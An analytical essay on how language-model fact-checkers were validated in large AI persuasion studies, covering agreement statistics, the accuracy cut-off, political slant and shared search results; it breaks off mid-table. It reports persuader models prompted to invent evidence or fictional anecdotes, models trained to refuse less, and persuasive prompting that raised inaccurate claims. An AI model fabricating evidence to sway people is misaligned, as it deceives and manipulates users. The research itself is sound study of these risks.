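Even a checker that passes this test may be unreliable on the claims that professionals dispute. Suppose a validation sample has 100 claims, and the evidence on 80 is clear enough that the checker and every professional correctly call them accurate. On the other 20, each professional is equally likely to say "accurate" or "false". Two professionals would agree on all 80 clear claims and, on average, 10 of the disputed ones, or 90% in total.

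Now consider three checkers that treat the disputed claims differently:

| Checker's verdict on disputed claims | Average agreement with a professional | Share of all claims marked false |
|---|---|---|
| Always "accurate" | 90% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 90% | about 10% |
| Always "false" | 90% | 20% |

All three agree with the professionals exactly as often as the professionals agree with each other. A checker that judged every disputed claim correctly would also score 90%, so average agreement can't be used to distinguish it from one that decided those claims by coin toss.

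The way a checker rates disputed claims can distort the results of an experiment. If one persuader sticks to well-documented facts and another makes many disputed claims, a checker that always rates disputed claims "false" will make the second persuader look much less truthful, while one that always rates them "accurate" will find no difference between the two.

Researchers can find out how much disagreement among professional fact-checkers matters by reporting the model's verdicts separately for claims on which the professionals were unanimous and claims on which they split. For the split claims, the professionals can compare evidence and try to agree on a verdict without seeing the model's. Some disagreements will end when one of them produces a document the others missed. Others will remain because the claim is ambiguous or experts on the subject disagree, and for those it is more honest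 to report a range than to count the model's verdict as correct.

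## Validating ratings on a sample: the UK study of 466,769 claims

Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, ran the largest study of AI persuasion so far. They had a language model rate 466,769 claims and hired two professionals to rate a sample of 198 messages. Their paper, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The finding about accuracy is based on the language model's ratings.

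### From conversation to score

Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a policy, such as lifting the two-child cap on benefits, from 0 to 100, then talked with a model that argued for it and rated it again. The three experiments had 76,977 participants but only 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once.

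The researchers randomly gave each persuading model one of eight prompts. The "information" prompt told it to lead with facts, specific studies and new evidence that the participant was unlikely to know. Other prompts called for storytelling, moral appeals or careful listening, and a basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

Some persuaders also had special training. In reward modelling, a separate model predicts how persuasive each of at least 12 draft replies would be, and the participant sees only the one predicted to be most persuasive. In supervised fine-tuning, the persuader learns to imitate conversations that changed people's minds.

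GPT-4o then extracted the claims, under instructions to keep places, dates, sources and qualifications and to leave out common knowledge. These instructions should prevent many lost hedges and attributions. But GPT-4o saw one message at a time, without the participant's last reply for context. The prompt also included the line "Just give your most truthful fact-check", which doesn't fit the task of copying out claims and may have led GPT-4o to correct or drop some of them.

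A version of GPT-4o with web search gave each claim an accuracy score from 0 to 100, with a short explanation and links. The prompt defined only the two ends of the scale and had no option for "not enough evidence", so the model had to choose a score even when it found nothing about a claim. The prompt didn't specify what score to give in that case.

The method can also miss made-up anecdotes. The storytelling prompt instructed the chatbot to begin with a story about someone it had recently spoken to online. The chatbot had spoken to no such person, but a web search can't establish that, and the extractor may not have treated the story as a checkable claim.

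### What the checker found

The mean score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the cut-off for counting as accurate. Accuracy varied widely, though. The table shows four commercial models from Study 3, the last of the three experiments. In each cell, the number after the arrow is for the information prompt, and the number before it is for the other seven prompts.

| Persuader | Claims per conversation | Rated accurate | Opinion change (points) |
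|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The information prompt made every model more persuasive and less accurate. In Study 2, it lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56%. The share of inaccurate claims in that study was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older, than for GPT-4.5.

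Reward modelling had a much smaller effect. It made the open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. For the commercial models in Study 3, it increased persuasion by 0.8 points and made no measurable difference to accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These contained 22.5 claims on average, of which the checker rated 30.0% inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average conversation. (The figures in their July 2025 preprint were slightly different, at 22.1 claims and 29.7%.) A participant in one of the 500 conversations therefore read an average of about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also 16 accurate claims instead of five.

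### What the two professionals did

The team hired the professionals through the KSJ fact-checking project and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each counted the checkable claims in all 198 messages and scored every claim and every whole message for accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers then averaged the two professionals' results for each message and compared the averages with the models' results. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88).

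The supplement gives separate correlations for each professional, here called A and B:

| Comparison | Number of claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model and A | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Model and B | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Model and the average of A and B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| A and B | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The checker's accuracy scores matched each professional's at least as closely as the professionals' scores matched each other. The professionals' scores correlated at only 0.67, and the noise in them lowers their correlations with the checker's scores. If the two professionals made independent errors, the usual correction for noise implies that the checker's scores would correlate at about 0.94 with the average scores of a very large panel of similar professionals.

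Averaging also explains why 0.84 is higher than the checker's correlations with A and B individually, which had a mean of 0.77. That mean is the figure to compare with the 0.67 correlation between the two professionals.

### Why 0.84 is too high for ordinary messages

The researchers chose the 198 messages so that the models' own accuracy scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the number of claims from 0 to 10. This was reasonable, because a random sample would have contained few inaccurate messages and shown little about how the checker handles them. But the wide spread also raises the correlation.

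The size of this effect can be estimated. A correlation of 0.84 means that the checker's scores account for 0.84², or about 71%, of the variation in the professionals' scores, leaving 29% unexplained. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. For ordinary conversations with this persuader, the published standard errors suggest a standard deviation of around 20. If the unexplained part stays the same while the checker's scores vary less, the explained part shrinks in proportion to the variance:

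0.71 × (20/29)² ≈ 0.34

r = √(0.34 / (0.34 + 0.29)) ≈ 0.73

So a correlation of about 0.73 is more realistic for ordinary messages. The same adjustment lowers the correlation between the two professionals from 0.67 to about 0.53, so the checker still compares well with them. The 0.73 estimate is rough, partly because single messages probably vary more than whole conversations, which would raise it somewhat.

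The scores being compared are also averages over all the claims in a message. Suppose a message makes four claims, and a professional scores them 100, 100, 0 and 0 while the checker scores them 0, 0, 100 and 100. They disagree completely about every claim, but both give the message an average of 50. Real errors cancel only partly, but they cancel more in messages with many claims. The sampled messages had up to ten claims, whereas the average message in that part of the study had about 0.4. The study counts single claims, and the correlation for those is probably lower.

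The professionals scored individual claims, so some of the missing evidence may already exist. Because each drew up a separate list, someone would first have to match claims across the lists. It would have been simpler to give both professionals the claims that GPT-4o extracted, as well as asking them to count claims themselves.

A larger problem is that all 198 messages came from one persuader, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In Study 3 it was the most accurate of the four models and made the fewest claims. The most striking results concern GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, but the validation did not measure error rates for any of them, or report separate error rates for the information prompt. If the checker makes more mistakes on one model's claims than on another's, it can create a false gap in accuracy between them or hide a real one.

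### The cut-off at 50

Because correlation ignores a constant difference between raters, a correlation of 0.84 doesn't establish that 50 is the right cut-off between accurate and inaccurate claims. Even without such a difference, if both sets of scores followed a bell curve centred on the cut-off, the checker and the professionals would agree on the verdict for only about 82% of messages at that correlation. Agreement should be higher in ordinary conversations, where fewer messages lie near the cut-off. But the published validation doesn't include sensitivity or specificity, which readers need to interpret a figure such as "30% inaccurate".

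The study's own results show how unstable the percentages can be. Two models appeared in both Study 2 and Study 3, with the same eight prompts and the same set of 697 policy positions. These are the results without reward modelling:

| Persuader | Mean score, Study 2 | Mean score, Study 3 | Rated accurate, Study 2 | Rated accurate, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 77 | 82 | 80% | 89% |
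| GPT-4.5 | 69 | 74 | 70% | 81% |

Both models improved by about the same amount within weeks, far more than chance would explain. Each also made almost the same number of claims in both studies, which suggests that its behaviour had changed little. The most likely explanation is a change in the checking, such as an update to the search model or different search results, although the conversations may also have differed in ways that didn't affect the number of claims.

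When the mean score rose by about five points, the share of claims scoring above 50 rose by nine to eleven points, which is four or five times the effect of reward modelling on accuracy. This drift does not undermine comparisons within one study, where every condition presumably went through the same checker, but it is a good reason not to compare GPT-4.5 in one study with Grok-3 in another. Researchers can detect it by saving a few hundred claims and having the checker rate them again with every new batch.

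Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses with average scores instead of the cut-off and reached the same conclusions. This supports the direction of their results, but the percentages are much less certain.

### Telling a model to lie

In Study 2, the researchers also tried to get a model to make false claims by telling Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to act as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. In 1,840 conversations with this prompt, the share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 4.3). Opinion change was 0.7 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference.

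An increase of 2.5 points is surprisingly small for a model that was allowed to make things up. Llama may have made little use of that permission. It probably didn't refuse outright, since the researchers had removed refusals from the conversations they used to train their Llama models. But the prompt allowed lies only where they would be more persuasive, and the model may have had enough real evidence to use. It may also have been making things up already, since the checker rated roughly a quarter of its claims inaccurate under the ordinary prompt.

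The other explanation is that Llama often made false claims and the checker missed them. For example, the persuader might write that "a 2022 study by the Halden Institute found that 20 mph limits cut injuries by 31%" when neither the study nor the institute exists. A search will find real research on speed limits, some of it reporting fewer injuries. The prompt did not specify whether to check the named study or the general point. A checker that looks for the study should give the claim a very low score, but one that judges the general point might give it 70.

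The two explanations imply very different amounts of lying. Suppose the checker marks 10% of true claims inaccurate. If it catches 90% of inventions, a 2.5-point increase in the share of claims marked inaccurate means about 3% of claims changed from true to invented. If it catches only 20%, the same increase means 25% did.

Several inexpensive tests could separate these explanations:

- Researchers could write a hundred claims with invented studies and figures, mix them with true claims of the same style, and count how many the checker catches.
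- A fact-checker who doesn't know which prompt produced each claim could look up the studies cited under both prompts. If many more of those under the lying prompt don't exist, Llama complied and the checker missed it.
- The persuader could receive a quota, such as two false claims in every five. If the checker still finds few, a person can read a small sample to see whether the persuader met it.

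The checker's written explanations would also be useful. If it often gave claims a score of 60 or 70 while noting that it couldn't find the study they cited, it was probably giving passing scores to fabrications.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the result as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of persuasive argument and not what makes it persuasive. The experiment is only weak evidence for this if Llama hardly lied, because a 2.5-point increase in inaccuracy is too small to change anyone's opinion much. The evidence is much stronger if Llama lied a great deal and the checker missed much of it, because participants then read many made-up claims and were no more persuaded.

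A second piece of evidence, which doesn't depend on the lying prompt, comes from comparing the average opinion change in each experimental condition with the number of claims and the number of inaccurate claims. In Study 3, each additional claim was associated with 0.31 points more opinion change, but if the claim was inaccurate, this fell by 0.30 points, to almost nothing. None of the studies showed a significant benefit from inaccurate claims after controlling for the total number of claims.

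This analysis compares conditions, not individual claims, so other differences between persuaders can affect the result. In the first set of conversations, each inaccurate claim appeared to reduce opinion change by more than three points. A more likely explanation for this pattern is that the smallest models were both inaccurate and unpersuasive.

### Why were the more persuasive conditions less accurate?

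David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that when a chatbot runs out of accurate evidence, it "has to start grasping at straws and making up claims". On this view, the volume of factual claims persuades people, and a model pushed to keep producing them eventually produces inaccurate ones.

The figures for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fit this well. It made 9.4 claims per conversation with the other prompts, about two of them inaccurate, and 27.8 with the information prompt, more than ten of them inaccurate. If the first nine or so claims with the information prompt were as accurate as those made with the other prompts, about 46% of the additional ones were inaccurate.

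Running out of evidence can't be the full explanation, however, because the March 2025 version was less accurate than the August 2024 version even when it made a similar number of claims. The August version made 10.9 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and the checker rated 84% of them accurate. The March version made slightly fewer with the other prompts, but the checker rated only 78% accurate. OpenAI's later training presumably changed many things at once, so comparing the two versions gives weaker evidence of a trade-off than the random assignment of prompts does.

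The claims may instead have become harder to confirm. A model that follows the information prompt will move from familiar statistics to obscure ones. The checker had no "not enough evidence" option, so it may have given low scores to many obscure claims even when they were true.

The checker's error rate would have to change a lot to explain the whole gap this way. Suppose exactly 10% of the March 2025 model's claims were false under every prompt, and the checker caught all of them. It would then have to reject 13% of true claims to rate 78% of all claims accurate with the other prompts, and 31% of true claims to rate 62% accurate with the information prompt. An error rate as high as 31% seems unlikely given how closely the checker's ratings followed the professionals' on the older GPT-4o. A smaller increase is quite plausible and would explain part of the gap. It could explain all of the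 2.2-point effect of reward modelling.

The way the study calculated accuracy may also contribute to the difference between prompts. The study averaged the share of accurate claims per conversation, leaving out conversations with no claims. In Study 3, this removed about 26% of conversations with the other prompts but fewer than 1% with the information prompt. If persuaders tend to avoid factual claims on topics where good evidence is scarce, those topics would lower the information prompt's average more than the others'. Comparing the prompts separately for each policy would show how much this matters.

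The results also don't support a general rule that more persuasive models are less accurate. Among the open models that the researchers trained in the same way, those built with ten times as much computing power were 1.8 points more persuasive, and their share of accurate claims was 5 percentage points higher. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the Llama models by 4.9 points without making them less persuasive. The least accurate model in the study, a tiny version of Qwen, 40% of whose claims were accurate, was also the least persuasive.

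The paper's discussion is suitably cautious, calling the pattern a "potential tradeoff" and concluding that optimising for persuasion "may come at some cost to truthfulness". Its abstract makes a stronger claim, describing a systematic decrease in accuracy. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) goes further, stating that the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate, which describes the information prompt well but not the study as a whole. An expert reaction from Science Media Centre Spain called the work very robust but noted that the experiments took place in an artificial setting.

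Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether their count of claims might be biased, since both GPT-4o and the professionals could have responded to a factual-sounding style. They repeated the analysis using participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, and the results were much the same. This makes it more likely that information itself persuades people. The ratings don't provide a similar check on accuracy, because participants can't tell how many of the facts they learned were false.

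A small sample could settle the main question. If the true gap between the two sets of prompts is as large as the checker's 62% and 78%, rating about 125 claims from each set, all from different conversations, would give professionals an 80% chance of detecting it. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid their annotators, two professionals could each rate all 250 claims for a total of $3,750. They should not know which prompt produced each claim, and they should be able to mark claims as impossible to verify. If they found the same gap among the claims they could verify, the claims' obscurity would be unlikely to explain it.

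## Testing the checker for political slant and shared errors

A checker has a political slant if it scores one side's claims lower than equally accurate claims from the other side. In an experiment where chatbots argue for rival candidates, a slant can make one side's chatbot look less accurate than it is. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reported that chatbots arguing for Donald Trump were much less accurate than those arguing for Kamala Harris. The accuracy scores came from a language model, so the result depends on that model rating both sides fairly.

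### The gap between pro-Harris and pro-Trump messages

In August and September 2024, 2,306 Americans each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for Harris or for Trump. Each conversation covered a policy issue or a personal characteristic, such as integrity, that mattered to the participant. The chatbot combined GPT-4o with web searches through Perplexity and was prompted to take a "fact-based" approach.

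Perplexity's Sonar Huge, a language model with web access, then gave 8,134 of the persuader's messages an accuracy score from 0 to 100. Pro-Trump messages scored 22.5 points lower on average, but the gap was much larger at the start of a conversation than at the end. Lin and colleagues' regression implies roughly these averages:

| Message | Pro-Harris | Pro-Trump | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88 | 53 | 35 |
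| Second | 89 | 63 | 26 |
| Third | 90 | 73 | 17 |
| Fourth | 92 | 83 | 9 |

A checker that deducted the same amount from the score of every pro-Trump message would not produce this pattern. Either the pro-Trump persuader became more accurate as it answered people's specific points, or its later messages contained less of whatever the checker was marking down.

When a referee asked whether the findings would hold for other models, Lin and colleagues took the opening texts of 400 participants and had 12 other models, including versions of Llama, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, write the first response. Pro-Trump responses scored lower for all 12, by an average of 48.7 points (95% confidence interval 44.9 to 52.5). The gap is therefore not peculiar to GPT-4o, but it could still come from a slant in the checker, because Sonar Huge rated these responses too.

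The gaps were much smaller in the team's other experiments:

| Vote | Lower-scoring side | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | Pro-Trump | 22.5 |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | Pro-Nawrocki | 6.3 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | Pro-Poilievre | 2.2 |
| Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs, 2024 | Neither | 1.0 (not significant) |

The more right-wing candidate scored lower in all three elections. But a checker that marked down right-wing politicians everywhere should have produced a larger gap in Canada. The checker could still be slanted against Trump specifically.

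The Polish gap also depended on the prompt, rising to 11.7 points when the persuader had instructions not to tailor its messages to the participant. That may be related to the American pattern, where the gap shrank as the persuader responded to what people wrote.

### Scores for opinions and one-sidedness

The study's supplement prints 16 excerpts, eight for each candidate, with the checker's evaluations. Some low scores are for plain errors. For example, a message stating that Harris supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, scored 25 because she had dropped the policy by 2024.

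Other messages lost points for lacking balance. One about Trump's support for school choice scored 20, partly because it left out the criticism that such policies take money from public schools. Another, about his promise to protect Social Security and Medicare, scored 75. The evaluation confirmed he had made the promise but noted that the message left out his earlier openness to cuts.

Leaving out the other side's case can mislead people, but it isn't a false statement, and every persuader was instructed to argue for one candidate. Scores become slanted if the checker penalizes this omission more often on one side than on the other. Among the excerpts that scored below 50, the evaluations mention bias or one-sidedness for three of the four pro-Trump excerpts and one of the four pro-Harris ones. Lin and colleagues chose the excerpts as illustrations, so these counts are weak evidence about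 the other messages, but it would be easy to code a random sample of evaluations in the same way.

The checker also treated speculation inconsistently. A passage about the strengths a female president might bring scored 100, and its evaluation mentioned the speculative tone but did not count it against the passage. A suggestion that Trump's economic policies could help businesses develop cleaner technology scored 20 because his record suggested otherwise. Either approach is defensible, but a fair comparison requires applying the same one to both candidates.

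Anecdotes caused a different problem. The school-choice message told the story of Diana Reyes, a mother in Las Vegas whose son went to private school on a voucher. The evaluation criticised the story as one-sided but didn't address whether Reyes is a real person.

In the published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Referee 2 asked whether the claim that Trump did "an effective job" managing the Covid pandemic is a factual claim or a subjective argument that nobody can fact-check. Lin and colleagues replied that the arguments about character rested on factual claims, and they added examples to the paper.

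In one of these examples, the persuader cited Trump's tax reforms and economic growth under his administration as evidence of his competence. The checker scored the message 25, mainly because much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. But how much credit a president deserves for growth is a matter of interpretation, so the example supports the referee's concern more than it answers it. The referee accepted the reply and recommended publication.

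The Canadian experiment provides further evidence that the scores reflect more than factual errors. In one condition, the prompt told the persuader not to use facts. A sample message compares Mark Carney to a ship's captain and a skilled gardener, which leaves a checker almost nothing to find false. Yet the average scores fell:

| | Ordinary prompt | No-facts prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Carney | 81.8 | 79.5 |
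| Pro-Poilievre | 79.5 | 72.3 |
| Gap | 2.2 | 7.2 |

The checker may have marked down vague praise, or the few facts that remained may have been less accurate. The analysis also includes fewer scored messages with the no-facts prompt (1,497 from 764 participants) than with the ordinary prompt (2,978 from 766 participants). Presumably the checker gave no score to many messages without factual claims.

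The same instruction made no significant difference to the scores in Poland, so the Canadian result isn't a general rule. Still, it is a warning sign that the gap in Canada more than tripled in the condition with the fewest facts to check.

A better procedure would be to extract the checkable claims from the 8,134 American messages and score only those. If most of the 22.5-point gap remained, the checker's treatment of opinions could not be the main cause. Outside researchers would need permission to try this, because Lin and colleagues published their data and analysis code but not the conversations. They worried that others could use the conversations to train manipulative models, and they consider requests for access case by case.

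### Validation on 207 news articles

To validate the checker, Lin and colleagues used 207 news articles from a 2021 study by Allen, Arechar, Pennycook and Rand, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. An internal Facebook algorithm had flagged the articles for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers had classified each article as true, mixed, false or "can't tell", and rated it on seven scales for qualities such as accuracy and objectivity. Another Perplexity model, Sonar Pro, then rated every article three times.

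| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation, model and the professionals' average | 0.79 |
| Correlation, model and a single professional (mean) | 0.69 |
| Correlation, two professionals (mean) | 0.62 |
| AUC, 114 articles on which the professionals were unanimous | 0.97 |
| AUC, the other 93 articles | 0.79 |
| ICC, the model's three ratings | 0.98 |

Lin and colleagues compare Sonar Pro's correlation with the average of the three professionals (0.79) to the average correlation between pairs of professionals (0.62). Averaging the professionals raises the first figure, as it did in the UK study. The fairer comparison uses Sonar Pro's average correlation with individual professionals, which they also report as 0.69. A fourth professional of the same quality would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three, so Sonar Pro, at 0.79, did slightly better than one more professional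 would have.

That is a good result for news articles. But on the 93 articles that the professionals disagreed about, the model ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order, taking the professionals' most common verdict as correct. Arguments about a candidate's competence or integrity are probably more like these articles than the ones on which the professionals all agreed.

The test could also make the checker look better than it was in the election experiment. A news article has a publisher, whose reputation is a useful clue to its accuracy. These articles had also been online for years, so the model may have found published fact-checks of some of them. The checker has neither advantage when it rates a chatbot's message. The error rates may also differ because the validation used Sonar Pro, while the American scores came from Sonar Huge.

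Most importantly, a high correlation doesn't rule out a political slant. Suppose an unslanted checker's scores have a standard deviation of 25 and correlate with the professionals' scores at 0.85. Now take 20 points off every article that favours one side, and assume that these make up half the articles and are as accurate as the rest. The variance of the scores rises from 25² = 625 to 725, and the correlation becomes:

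0.85 × √(625/725) ≈ 0.79

So the checker could have a slant nearly as large as the whole American gap and still show a correlation of 0.79. To detect such a slant, researchers would have to compare the checker's scores with the professionals' separately for articles that favour each side.

### Validation by a politically balanced crowd

Lin and colleagues tested for slant more directly with 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who read statements from the American experiment alongside Perplexity's evaluations and rated their agreement with each evaluation on a six-point scale. About 20 people rated the evaluation of each of the 80 statements. Agreement averaged 4.37 overall, and the average for every statement was above the midpoint of 3.5, though the lowest was only 3.63.

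Lin and colleagues conclude from this that the partisan gap "cannot be dismissed as resulting from bias" in the checker's evaluations. That is too strong, because the crowd saw the checker's verdict before judging it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) reports two experiments in which 705 Americans discussed headlines with chatbots. People changed their minds about whether a headline was true even when the chatbot's fact-check was wrong or inconclusive. The fact-checks also worked largely regardless of whether people thought the chatbot shared their politics. Republicans' agreement with an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that it was fair to Trump.

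The combined average can also hide disagreement between the parties. It would be about 4.37 if Democrats averaged 5.2 and Republicans averaged 3.5, the exact neutral point.

The crowd members rated a finished evaluation, which is much easier than checking a claim, although Vargiu and Nai's referee report described the crowd as a second fact-check of the chatbots' claims. It would have been better for them to rate the statements without seeing the checker's verdict. Allen and colleagues had already found that politically balanced groups of laypeople agree with professionals about as well as professionals agree with one another.

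Researchers could also show half the participants the real evaluation and the other half a version with the opposite score and an equally confident explanation. If people agreed with both versions about equally, their agreement with the real one would mean very little.

### Three explanations for the partisan gap

The American gap could come from the persuader, from the sources the checker found, from the checker's judgement, or from some combination of these.

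In their commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai favour the persuading model, rather than the checker, as the source of the difference in accuracy. They suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. Models may have learned more accurate arguments for Harris than for Trump, or arguing for Trump's integrity may require more false claims than arguing for Harris's.

If missing information caused part of the gap, access to search should narrow it. The 12-model test offers some support for this view. Those models appear to have written their responses without web search, and their gap was 48.7 points. The gap was about 35 points for the first messages of the original persuader, which could search. This evidence is only suggestive because the comparison is between different models.

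The most direct test is to have professionals rate messages from both sides without seeing the checker's scores. The checker's slant is then:

slant = (checker − professionals, pro-Trump) − (checker − professionals, pro-Harris)

Suppose the checker rates pro-Trump messages 67 on average and pro-Harris messages 90, while the professionals rate them 77 and 88. The checker's slant is then (67 − 77) − (90 − 88) = −12 points. This slant would explain about half of the checker's 23-point gap, and a real difference in accuracy would explain the rest. If the difference between the checker's and the professionals' ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points, about 70 messages from each side, all from different conversations, would give an 80% chance of detecting a slant this large. Professionals can have political leanings too, so it would help to have a politically balanced crowd rate the same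 messages blind.

The sources could create a gap even if the checker judged them fairly. A search might return more criticism of one candidate, or fact-checkers might have examined one candidate's claims more thoroughly. DeVerna and colleagues analysed the reliability and political orientation of the pages that models cited in the PolitiFact test, and a persuasion study could do the same for each side. It could also have the same model judge the same claims using different evidence, such as official statistics, legislation and speech transcripts. If the gap shrank, the original sources had caused part of it. This works better for claims about policy than for claims about character, which official records rarely settle.

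Many language models lean left when asked for their political opinions. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the voting-advice tool Wahl-O-Mat to compare models' answers with the positions of German parties. The models were closer to left-leaning parties, and the larger models leaned furthest left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a study of 43 models in which 76% preferred the Democratic side in the 2024 US presidential race, but notes that such tests use abstract questionnaires instead of practical tasks. A model that prefers Harris may still check claims about her fairly, as a professional with a party preference can.

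*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) studies fact-checking more directly, using a system in which Llama 3.1 wrote passages for and against claims. The model refused to write supporting passages for some claims, including ones about Trump and Covid-19, but readily wrote passages against them. In such cases, a checker that collects arguments on both sides before reaching a verdict would have arguments for only one side. The model in the published example of a refusal is small and dates from 2024, so current checkers may behave differently.

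Researchers can isolate the checker's judgement by keeping a claim the same and changing only who makes it. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave models PolitiFact claims with made-up profiles of the people posting them, then changed only the person's job. They also varied details that should never matter, such as the person's star sign, to see how much the answers changed anyway.

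Among six families of open models, only those trained with one particular recipe came to rate claims from people in lower-status jobs as less credible, and the effect was less than one percentage point. None of seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, showed this effect. But when a speaker's profile mentioned two earlier posts rated false, the six commercial models that answered on a 100-point scale rated the new claim 1.3 to 7.0 points more likely to be false.

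A persuasion study could use the same design with a claim that suits either side, such as an official inflation figure, and tell the checker that it came from a pro-Harris or a pro-Trump message. A difference in scores would reveal a slant. The simplest precaution is not to tell the checker which side a message supports.

That precaution can't remove Trump's name from a claim about Trump. For those claims, professionals could select matched pairs. For example, a pair could contain one job figure for each candidate, with both exaggerating the official number by the same percentage. An unslanted checker should give both about the same score.

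Comparing ratings of ordinary posts can't replace such tests. AlDahoul and Zaki note that, in a study by Renault and colleagues, AI assistants rated Republicans' posts as less accurate when people asked about them on X, but the posts themselves may have differed in accuracy.

### Persuaders and checkers from the same family

A checker can also favour its own output (self-preference) or that of related models, such as others from the same company (family preference). Either bias could distort a comparison of how accurate different persuaders are.

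Evidence of self-preference varies a great deal between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that the GPT models it tested and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own output higher. GPT and Claude models also favoured output from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral models did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that can process both images and text, and found relatively weak self-preference in GPT-4o and stronger self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

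Some models judge their own output more harshly than other models do. On one standard set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found self-preference ranging from −38% to +90%, relative to other models' judgements of the same answers. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen model preferred its own family's writing slightly less often than other judges did. We therefore can't predict the direction of a checker's error just from knowing that it is related to the persuader.

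A model's high score for its own output may also be deserved, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the model's scores with reference judgements of the same answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from different model families rate the same material but never their own output, which separates family preference from self-preference.

Persuasion researchers can combine the two approaches. Here two checkers and a group of professionals rate claims by two persuaders (the figures are invented):

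| | Checker from family A | Checker from family B | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims by persuader A | 84 | 76 | 78 |
| Claims by persuader B | 70 | 77 | 74 |

According to the professionals, persuader A is 4 points more accurate. With the checker from A's own family, its lead grows to 14 points, and with the checker from family B, it falls one point behind. A study that used only one of these checkers would get the size or even the direction of the difference wrong.

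In the UK study, a version of GPT-4o checked claims by GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, so a preference for its own model family could explain a small part of the accuracy gap between OpenAI's models and Grok-3. That preference can't have been the only influence, because the checker rated the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as much less accurate than the August 2024 version.

The studies of self-preference mostly concern the quality of whole answers, where taste plays a larger role than in fact-checking. Shared errors may be a bigger problem than self-preference. If a checker has learned the same wrong figures as a related persuader, it will catch a smaller share of that persuader's false claims than of other persuaders'.

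Using a checker from another company should reduce this risk but won't remove it, because the models from three providers in Hobbs and Hinson's panel seemed to fail mostly on the same claims.

### Shared search results

In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, both the persuader and the checker used Perplexity. If a search led the persuader to a misleading page, the checker might have found the same page and counted it as support.

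Suppose two persuaders each make 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. Persuader A doesn't search and makes up all 100. Persuader B uses the same search service as the checker, copies 60 of its false claims from misleading pages and makes up the other 40. If the checker catches 80% of the made-up claims but only 30% of the copied ones, the results are:

| | Persuader A | Persuader B |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up claims caught | 80 of 100 | 32 of 40 |
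| Copied claims caught | None made | 18 of 60 |
| Measured share of false claims | 8% | 5% |

Persuader B looks more truthful, although both were wrong equally often.

In the 12-model test, GPT-4o's first responses scored an average of 54, while those of the original persuader, which combined GPT-4o with Perplexity, averaged 66. Search probably made the persuader more accurate, but some of the 12-point difference may similarly have come from the persuader and the checker relying on the same pages.

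Shared search could also affect the partisan gap. The persuader searched only when a separate model decided it was necessary. If that model triggered searches more often in pro-Harris conversations, those messages would have benefited more from any overlap between the persuader's sources and the checker's. Researchers with access to the logs could compare the gap in messages written with a search to the gap in those written without one.

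They could also have the checker re-rate a sample of messages using a different search service. In new studies, it is worth saving the address of every page that the persuader and the checker use, so that software can flag each claim that both took from the same page. The checker can then look for a second source that doesn't depend on that page.

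## When true claims add up to a misleading argument

A checker with no political slant can rate every claim correctly and still give a misleading argument a high score, because an argument can mislead people using only true statements, which is called paltering. Costello and colleagues encountered this problem in 2026 in four experiments where a language model argued for or against a conspiracy theory.

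### Four experiments with 3,996 people

American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how true it was from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned each of them a persuader that argued for or against the theory, and participants then rated the theory again.

| Study | Persuader | Participants | Instruction about accuracy |
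|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, retrained to refuse less | 1,092 | May invent evidence |
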